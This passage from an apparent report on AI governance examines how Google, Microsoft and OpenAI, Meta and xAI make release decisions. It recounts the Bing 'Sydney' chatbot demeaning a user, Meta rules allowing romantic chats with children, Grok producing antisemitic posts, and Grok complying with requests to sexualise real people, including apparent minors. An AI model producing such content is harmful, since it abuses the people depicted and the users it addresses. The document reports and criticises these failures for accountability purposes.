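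| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Promised "shortly" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not on the list on 23 November | Unclear |

The Argon documents are far better than those of spring 2025. On the day of the general release, Google published a post on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing, resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and the risk of losing control of the model.

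Carbon came a month later. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as Google's strongest model, so its absence from the list for almost two weeks after the general release was odd. Google may have published a card elsewhere, or treated Carbon as a version of Argon. Google's framework allows it to skip a full assessment of a new version if the changes do not undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

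### Has a DeepMind safety finding changed a Google product?

The public record contains no clear case in which a safety finding by Google DeepMind delayed or stopped a Google product. Several cases come close, the earliest from before the merger.

Around 2021 Google declined to release a chatbot built by its own researchers. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had said, at least once, that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. This restraint came from Google rather than DeepMind, and Google abandoned it under competition from ChatGPT.

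Google launched its Bard chatbot in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had judged that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team, had overruled them. The finding came from this team and not from DeepMind's researchers. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the team's assessment and sent it to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch. If she is right, the finding reached those leaders and may have narrowed the release, though they read a milder version of it if her team's account is correct.

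In February 2024, ten months after the merger, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Users had found that it produced historically inaccurate images, such as German soldiers of the Second World War who were Black or Asian. Google took about six months to bring the feature back. The company showed that it could reverse a release quickly, but it was responding to problems found by users and to widespread ridicule.

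*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave Argon to a select group of cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails, through its Fairwind Program. Google did the same with Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary in the software directory TrustList, adds that Google took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release and gave no date for wider access.

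These restrictions changed who could use the models and when, and concern about cyberattacks was surely part of the reason. But both models became generally available 13 days after they were announced, which looks more like a planned head start for defenders than a response to something testers found. The wait may also have given the government time to finish its tests.

Safety test results may have changed models' safeguards more often than their release dates. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash with updated protections against misuse for weapons and hacking, the two areas in which the model had reached an alert threshold. Google's framework calls for a response plan when a model reaches such a threshold, so the result probably contributed to the update. But the model card doesn't link the two, and Google might have updated the protections anyway.

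Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in August 2026, but sources inside the company told Axios that low morale was part of the reason.

Google DeepMind's safety staff may have influence even though there is no documented case of it. If they got a problem fixed during training, nobody outside the company would hear of it. Google has also had fewer leaks about safety reviews than OpenAI, and no trial has forced its executives to testify about them. But the company could easily supply an example, if it has one, by adding a sentence to a model card recording that the governance function had sent a model back, and why.

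## Microsoft: a responsible AI office and a joint safety board with OpenAI

Microsoft builds some AI models of its own, but it has also put OpenAI's models into Bing, Copilot and many other products, so a launch can involve safety staff, lawyers and executives at two companies. Inside Microsoft, a central office writes the rules and product teams apply them. The two companies also created a joint board to review each of OpenAI's most capable models before release.

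### Advisers, rule-writers and product teams

Microsoft's oldest body for AI ethics is Aether, short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. Horvitz has chaired it since. Aether's specialists in technology, law and ethics advise Microsoft's leaders, and in 2019 they helped form the Office of Responsible AI, which writes and administers the company's AI rules. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's lead lawyer, has led the Office from the start, according to a speaker biography from ChIPs.

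| Body | Work | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Aether | Advice on new risks and hard questions | Senior leadership |
| Office of Responsible AI | Company rules, reviews of sensitive cases, public policy | The board of directors, in one Microsoft account |
| Responsible AI Council | Quarterly oversight of the whole programme | Its leaders are Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer |
| Product groups | Tests and safeguards for their own products | Their own vice-presidents |

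It is unclear whether the Office reports to Microsoft's board of directors. In an article about its internal AI projects, Microsoft wrote that the Office "reports into" the board. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says only that the company's responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with a board committee on environmental, social and public policy. If Crampton reports to the directors, she can bypass the executives and take a dispute directly to the board. If she only briefs the directors, she may depend on those executives for her budget. The 2026 report is probably the better guide because it is the more formal document.

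The Office handles both product policy and public policy, so the people who write rules for Microsoft's engineers also help shape legislation. They probably learn early what the law will require. They also have a reason to prefer rules that Microsoft can easily show it has followed.

The Council brings these people together with the managers who would have to pay for a fix. Crampton wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that the Council's meetings included Aether, the Office and senior business managers accountable for carrying out the rules. Below them, "champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the rules day to day.

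In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft changed its rules more than its organisation. In 2025 the Office started a programme to advise teams on new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, before a formal policy exists. By September 2026 Microsoft had rewritten its main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which now has separate chapters for AI that Microsoft develops and AI that it takes from other companies. A new policy on emotional conversations requires teams to prevent a chatbot from behaving too much like a person and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. OpenAI's release process had no test for these problems when the company launched the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

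### The team that Microsoft closed

Until March 2023 Microsoft had another group, the ethics and society team, that worked directly with designers. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A former employee said people read the Office's principles and did not know how to apply them. The team was supposed to explain how, and to write rules where the Office had not provided any. It designed a role-playing game in which product staff imagined how their work might hurt someone, and later looked for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models.

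In October 2022 Microsoft transferred most of the team, leaving about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the staff that pressure from Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". When one employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into the product teams. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans, and on 6 March 2023 Microsoft closed the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

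Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in the Office and across its product teams. That may well be true, and Montgomery's argument for putting them closer to the products was much the same as the one Google and OpenAI later gave. But the former employees were complaining that nobody would now help designers turn principles into features. More staff elsewhere would address that complaint only if some of them did this work.

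A memo about Bing Image Creator, a picture generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E, gives some idea of the team's influence. In 2022 the team found that a prompt containing little more than an artist's name could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. It also warned of damage to Microsoft's brand, presumably because managers would take that more seriously than harm to artists.

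Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since there are other ways to make copying harder. The finding evidently reached people who could change the product, but those people decided how to address it.

Product teams do sometimes choose to make safety changes that leave a product less useful. When Microsoft tested its own image generator, MAI-Image-1, in 2025, staff noticed that it might add children to a scene when the user had not asked for any. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. This is Microsoft's own account, and it fits Montgomery's argument. It was also an easier case, because few customers would want the added children, whereas many people wanted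 pictures in a famous artist's style.

### A safety board shared by two companies

Microsoft and OpenAI could examine models together through the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, dated 26 October 2023, that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. The review included attempts to discover what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had applied this process to several models, including GPT-4.

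Sharing the board made sense because OpenAI's researchers knew the model, while Microsoft's engineers knew the product and its users. Each company could also notice when the other was rushing. But the board still faced commercial pressure, since both companies expected to make money from the launch. Microsoft told investors in early 2023 that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

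### The test in India

In November 2022 Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot called Sydney on the public in India, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told a user named Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots of the exchange, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt".

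Microsoft released the new Bing more widely in February 2023, and a New York Times journalist soon had a similarly disturbing conversation with it. Scott responded that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot, Sydney, outside the lab in India three months earlier. As Semafor noted, the company did not at first disclose that test or what it might have learned from it.

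OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. It is not clear whether OpenAI gave the warning through the joint board.

People later gave conflicting accounts of whether that board had reviewed the model before Microsoft tried it on users.

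| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft | The companies had used the board's review process for GPT-4 |
| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Some colleagues thought Microsoft had not properly tested an updated GPT-4 before adding it to Bing |
| June 2024 | Microsoft | This did not happen |
| May 2026 | Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI | Microsoft used GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had evaluated it |

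Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues believed, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated this as his only specific complaint. Campbell's account, summarised by NeuronFeed, is more definite, and she gave it under oath in the Musk trial. She was a witness for Musk's side, as Piedmont Exedra reported, but she conceded when OpenAI's lawyers pressed her that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company. Microsoft also had an interest in the answer, because by the time of the trial it was a defendant, accused of aiding and abetting OpenAI, according to KTVU.

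Campbell is probably right that the test came before the review. Her account is compatible with what Microsoft wrote in October 2023, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before OpenAI released it widely in March 2023. Microsoft's statement would then have been accurate, but a reader would have assumed that the review came before any member of the public used the model.

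A limited trial is a sensible way to find problems before a global launch, and nobody has shown that this one seriously injured anyone. But Gupta and other users were dealing with the same chatbot whether Microsoft called it a test or a launch, and the company's own description of the board's remit included use in a product. The people in charge may have thought the board's rules covered only launches. If a team can avoid a review by calling a launch a test, it will be tempted to do so whenever it is short of time.

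OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out about the test. It was one of the warning signs before they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Windows Central relayed a report that Altman had been "in attendance" but had not shared the information, though OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. If the report is accurate, the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them that a launch had bypassed the company's safeguard.

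### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model had to go to the safety board at all. Murati testified that Altman had misreported the lawyers' advice on this question. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) identifies the board as the Deployment Safety Board.

TokenFeed, a news digest, reported that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. This contradicts the claim by Musk's lawyer that the model had no review, and the digest is too weak a source to settle which account is right. If the digest is right, the safeguard worked because a senior executive did not take the chief executive's word and knew which lawyer to ask, and a more junior employee might not have done either.

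Some reports conflate the two disputes. According to an account reposted by SarkariForms, former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before its launch in India. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a year after the Bing test, so the reporter, or possibly McCauley, seems to have combined separate events.

A board with full authority to refuse a model has no effect if nobody brings the model to it. In India, Microsoft apparently started the test without waiting for the board. With GPT-4 Turbo, a claim about legal advice could have exempted the model from the board's review. Stricter thresholds or more expert members would not have helped in either case.

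Two fairly cheap controls might have prevented or caught a release without the board's approval. The companies could have set up their servers to block outside users from a new model until the board had recorded its approval or a lawyer had granted an exemption in writing. Someone outside the product teams could also have compared the models in use with the board's approvals every week and reported any mismatch to the directors of both companies, so that OpenAI's directors would not have had to rely on Altman to tell them.

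### Who makes the final decision now

For its own most capable models, Microsoft gives the final decision to "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. This rule is in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, which has the same title as an OpenAI document. The framework does not name the officers. Smith and Scott are the obvious candidates because they lead the Responsible AI Council. If Scott is one of them, he would, like Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, have both a technical job and a say over safety.

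The officers receive the results of tests done before and after safeguards were added, along with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must include arguments that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that customers can use the model securely. The officers must also judge whether staff honestly tried to find out everything the model could do. This requirement is useful because it makes the people who accept the risk answerable for the quality of the testing too.

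Microsoft still limits how risky a model can be at release, as OpenAI did until 2025. It rates risk as low, medium, high or critical, and a model must be rated medium or below after safeguards before release. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk to medium, it promises to pause both development and deployment. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in February 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for them, so no test result in either area could put a model over the limit.

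Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft says its internal auditors and board oversee the framework. The framework does not require anyone to tell the board about individual release decisions.

The framework would probably not apply to a repeat of the Indian test. It mainly covers models that Microsoft develops. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft put into Bing with few changes would normally go through Microsoft's general review of generative AI products instead.

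That review handled nearly 2,500 cases in the year to June 2026. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software selects the requirements that apply. Riskier uses get a closer review, and the Office of Responsible AI supported more than 450 of these in the same year. One covered Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

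Microsoft has so many products that some automatic sorting is unavoidable, and it says it has added quality checks. But the people who want to launch a product still provide the first description of it, and if an employee describes a public trial as a minor experiment, the trial may get a lighter review than it needs. The framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, and it is unclear whether the board still meets.

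## Meta and xAI: companies where a controlling founder settles disputes

Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Anthropic's seven founders also hold most of the votes on general matters, but they share those votes among themselves. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Directors who tried to dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk could expect to lose their own seats.

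### Meta's researchers move towards its products

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has put chatbots into all three. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, which looked for problems such as bias in the company's models. Most of the team moved to the generative AI product group, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Microsoft had said much the same eight months earlier when it closed its ethics and society team.

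Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI scientists, founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, and it published much of its work. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that FAIR would work more closely with the generative AI product group. In mid-2025 he put both into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI. The division cut about 600 jobs that October, some of them at FAIR, and in November LeCun said he was leaving to start a company.

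LeCun's exit is weak evidence of a dispute about safety. He has long dismissed fears that AI will escape human control, and his main disagreement with the industry was about whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence. But Meta lost a senior scientist willing to contradict its strategy in public.

It is harder to establish who owns a release decision. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave final approval of its most capable models to a leadership team whose members it did not name. The framework covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Changes to ordinary products went through separate reviews, and NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them. Product staff would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an answer at once. Wang now has authority over both the researchers and the AI product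 teams, and Zuckerberg is above him. When child-safety staff and product managers disagreed about chatbots in 2024, before Wang arrived, employees attributed the outcome to Zuckerberg.

### A rulebook that several departments approved

Meta set the rules for its chatbots in an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Reuters obtained the document in 2025, and Global News carried the story under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

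The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had evidently considered where to set the limit and written examples for each side of it.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. These checks may have failed because each department read the 200 pages for its own kind of problem, with lawyers looking for illegal content and engineers for rules that contractors could apply consistently. Each may also have assumed that another had considered the passages about children. A public policy team is an odd choice to approve product rules, although one might have expected it to foresee how legislators would react to them.

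Meta's history as a social network may have contributed too. The standards included a warning that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. This resembles content moderation, where the task is to decide which posts are bad enough to remove. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting users post troubling material is different from a platform producing it itself. A rule that is tolerable for users' posts can be far too loose for a chatbot's answers.

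Reuters sent Meta questions in early August 2025. By the time Reuters published its story on 14 August, Meta had removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages had been "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the new version. It had no comment on a rule that let the chatbot write a racist argument about intelligence on request.

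Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Meta that it had changed the rules only after the press exposed them. He had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023.

If the passages were an error, Stone did not say who was responsible for it. The weakness of joint approval is that a Meta lawyer, lobbyist, engineer or ethicist could each blame the other three, whereas OpenAI's rules at least make one person accountable for accepting a risk. Several approvals can still be useful, because one careful reader is enough to catch a bad rule. They would work better if each department had to record what it had checked, and if the rules on children needed the consent of a named child safety specialist.

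### What Zuckerberg decided about AI companions

Meta did have such specialists, and some of their emails are now public. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its social networks. When the state later asked for records about chatbots, Meta replied that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible". The state won that dispute at a hearing in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

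The resulting documents became public on 26 January 2026. They concern AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities that Meta released in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that safety staff were especially worried about romantic scenarios between adults and minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults have romantic companions presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because it sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise, and worried that teenagers might use them mainly for sexual conversation.

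These senior staff had relevant expertise, and it was their job to make the safety finding they made. The evidence about Zuckerberg's response is second-hand, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote.

| Date | Employees' account of Zuckerberg's position |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and stop adults using underage companions for romance |
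| 20 February 2024 | Be "less restrictive than proposed", stress choice and "non-censorship", and allow adults racier conversations |
| March 2024 | No parental controls for the chatbots |

New Mexico argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's advice. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it selected showed Zuckerberg ordering Meta to keep explicit companions from younger users and to prevent adults from creating underage ones for romance. The documents support Stone on those two points and the state on others. Zuckerberg approved access for minors although staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, and employees sought without success to let parents switch the chatbots off.

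One employee described how that argument ended: "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision." If the product's managers could cite Zuckerberg, they did not have to answer the safety staff's reasons. People lower down could not easily check what he had said, whether he had heard their case, or whether he meant his answer to apply to this question. In a company with an ordinary chief executive they might have appealed to a director, but Zuckerberg also chairs Meta's board.

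Meta's chatbots did not stay within even the limits Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that they included sexualised underage characters and would take part in sexual role-play with users of any age. The rulebook that Reuters exposed in August was looser than the position employees had attributed to Zuckerberg eighteen months earlier. Either he changed his mind, or the company did not carry out his decision. After a founder settles a dispute, someone still has to check that the product follows the decision, and at Meta the people with the most reason to check had just lost the argument.

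In January 2026, two years after Sinha's email, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions altogether until it had built a new version. It did so the week before the documents came out and shortly before the trial.

The trial dealt mostly with social media. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and set a $375 million penalty. The judge then held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He remarked that Meta had spent much time showing how teenagers got around its age checks, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and adults from simulating such interactions with a minor.

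The judge also credited Meta with significantly improving its protection of adolescents during the lawsuit. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced 13 safety measures in the past year. It may have planned some of them anyway. Under the judgment, Meta cannot weaken the required protections for five years unless the state or the court agrees, so someone other than Zuckerberg can now block such a change. The order applies only in New Mexico, sets no deadline for the new features, and faces an appeal, as PBS noted.

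### xAI's framework on paper

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it with his social network X in 2025. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people privately and replies publicly when someone tags it in a post on X.

xAI first stated its safety rules in a draft published in February 2025 (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI promised a new version within three months. The next version is dated 20 August, six months after the draft (xAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report, although it had made the same Seoul commitments as Google.

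A third version, from xAI (2025), is dated 30 December. It was more exact than most companies' frameworks in one respect, because it contained two numerical conditions for release:

- a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
- it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

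The second condition is weak, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. How strict a fixed threshold is depends on who sets it. The framework gave responsibility for each danger to "risk owners" but did not name them or say who could overrule them. It also said that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks found by a particular test. Its example, a hacking tool for trusted defenders, is reasonable, but xAI did not say who would weigh the benefits against the risks.

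The latest framework from xAI (2026), in force since 30 June, drops both numbers. It makes an acceptable risk assessment a condition of public release, which is firmer than before. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions "internal governance structures" without describing them. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI reserves the right to assess other risks, but the list does not include sexual imagery, which had caused the company's worst scandal six months earlier.

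### Three changes to Grok's instructions

xAI presented Grok's exposure on X as a safeguard, because staff could watch how the public used it and respond quickly to problems. In 2025 users did find problems quickly, several of which xAI had created itself.

In February users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and Musk had not been involved. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he added (Fortune, 2025). Publishing the prompt was a good safeguard that few competitors had adopted, but one employee had still been able to change Grok's answers to millions of people about the company's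 owner.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review process, and promised to stop staff from changing the prompt without a review. Two months later, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages after it was told to be blunter, an episode that The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) covers. Either the new review did not cover that change or somebody approved it. xAI removed the instruction and apologised within days.

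All three were quick to undo, because a system prompt is a few paragraphs of text and nobody at xAI was publicly defending the results. The dispute over sexualised images was harder to settle, because Musk wanted fewer restrictions and the feature was attracting users.

### Sexualised images on X

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* in The Washington Post. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and championed a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. The company relaxed its rules on sexual content and released flirtatious AI companions. One person who worked on the image generator said requests to "undress" somebody were common from that spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

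Two groups of safety staff might have stopped this. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. At X, safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. But Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that these teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact and had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. X's ordinary filters did not help much either, because they matched uploads against a database of known illegal images, which would not include an image Grok had just made.

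In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter another person's photograph. One source told CNN's Gold that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. At about the same time, as xAI was giving the tool to far more people, three employees announced they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a safety team working on how Grok was trained; and Alex Chen, who led work on its personality and behaviour. The timing does not establish why they left.

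Grok began producing sexualised images in large numbers in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that it produced 3 million in the eleven days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Any such count of children depends on judging age from a picture. A separate analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images by AI Forensics found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and that Grok had complied with some requests to put minors in erotic positions.

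xAI's framework, revised on 30 December, had assigned staff to watch public comments on X for warning signs. On 1 January an employee told a worried user that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Two days later Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which placed the responsibility on users. When CNN asked for comment, xAI sent its automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

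Musk later said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that when somebody tricked Grok, the company fixed the bug immediately. This did not address most of the complaint, because many of the images showed real people in underwear or bikinis, and users had got them just by asking.

His general objection to restrictions has some merit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a filter that scans for children would have been feasible, but that such filters slow a model down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. A founder who thinks rival chatbots refuse too much may well be less willing to accept those drawbacks. That position is much harder to defend when the photographs show real people who have not consented, and hardest when they show children.

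X first limited image generation to paying users, which critics said only made money from the abuse. On 14 January it stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The separate Grok app was to block such images only where they were illegal, and The Washington Post found that Americans could still make them in the app.

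### "Everyone's job is safety"

By February half of xAI's founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Two former employees gave The Verge a different account. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and the other said Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because, to him, "safety means censorship" (relayed in Futurism's *Safety Last*). One of the former employees said staff "survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" (The Decoder).

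The anonymous former employees' account agrees with what other sources told CNN and The Washington Post, though former employees are not neutral witnesses. Their phrase "zero safety whatsoever" is an exaggeration, because the company was at least filtering questions about biological weapons.

Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). OpenAI's Superalignment team is some support for his view, since a separate safety team without power can achieve little. But X's safety staff could not find the right person to tell, and if safety were everyone's job at xAI, any team should have taken the warning. Shared responsibility failed there much as shared approval failed at Meta.

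Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit against xAI in California by Devin Kim, a former engineer. Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that the company neglected safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give a presentation on the subject to leaders who could have acted on it. Three months later, xAI promised in its framework that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

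### Nobody inside to reverse the decision

At both companies, it is easier to identify who decides than at Google DeepMind. This has advantages, because Zuckerberg and Musk can impose an expensive safeguard without fearing a shareholder revolt and withdraw a product without a committee's permission. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom users had depicted in abusive Grok images, said Musk could have stopped the images single-handedly and that he often messaged xAI's engineers about Grok's behaviour. She was in a custody dispute with him, but few people who have described the company would dispute his power. Salvaggio (2026) argued on similar grounds that Musk was personally culpable.

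Founder control is a weakness when the founder is the person who needs correcting. A source told CNN that staff had consistently raised concerns about Grok's content, including with Musk himself. If so, the concerns reached the person who could act on them, and the release did not change. An adviser overruled at OpenAI might still hope that the board's safety committee would ask questions, but directors who asked questions at Meta or xAI could not enforce a decision against a founder with most of the votes.

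A founder can also take rising usage as proof that he was right. In the first 19 days of January, daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and the app entered the top ten free apps on Apple's store. Musk celebrated the rankings on X while regulators were opening investigations. Notoriety probably attracted many of those users, but nobody at xAI could use the figures to make a commercial argument for restraint.

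### What outsiders changed

For the decisions that mattered most, the effective pressure came from outside.

| Decision | Earlier warning inside | Outside pressure | What changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules | None public | Questions from Reuters, August 2025 | Passages on romance with children removed within two weeks |
| Meta's AI companions for teenagers | January 2024 | New Mexico wins the records, November 2025 | Access removed about eleven weeks later |
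| Grok's February 2025 prompt | None public | Users' posts on X | Reversed immediately, by xAI's account |
| Grok's image editing | During 2025 | Public outcry and regulators, from late December | Blocked on X by 14 January, about two weeks later |

Meta's staff objected to the companions two years before teenagers lost access to them. A June 2025 post on X about Grok undressing women had more than 27 million views, but xAI took another seven months to block such edits. These delays cannot have been mainly technical, because both companies could act within days or weeks once a problem was public.

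Journalists and courts are a poor substitute for someone inside the company who can say no. They usually act after the harm is done, and they correct only what they can see. Meta removed the passages that Reuters was about to publish but kept others. xAI restricted the public account on X more tightly than the app, where the results were less visible.

Some of the pressure has lasted longer. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models to detect abuse and protect children. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company warned investors about the mode before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X and xAI, had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025, so it still needs users. In October 2026, SpaceX testified about AI safety to New York's city council, but only after missing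 an earlier meeting and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026).

On 1 December New Mexico sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)). The claims are unproven. The state's case against Meta produced the emails about Zuckerberg, and this one could similarly show who at xAI received the warnings and what Musk told them to do.

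## Independent risk functions in banks and at NASA, and what AI law requires

For decades, banks and NASA have employed people to question the risks that more powerful colleagues want to take. Both still had disasters, and public investigators reconstructed who knew what in more detail than is available for most AI launches. The European Union has since borrowed the banks' approach for its AI rules.

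### The three lines of defence

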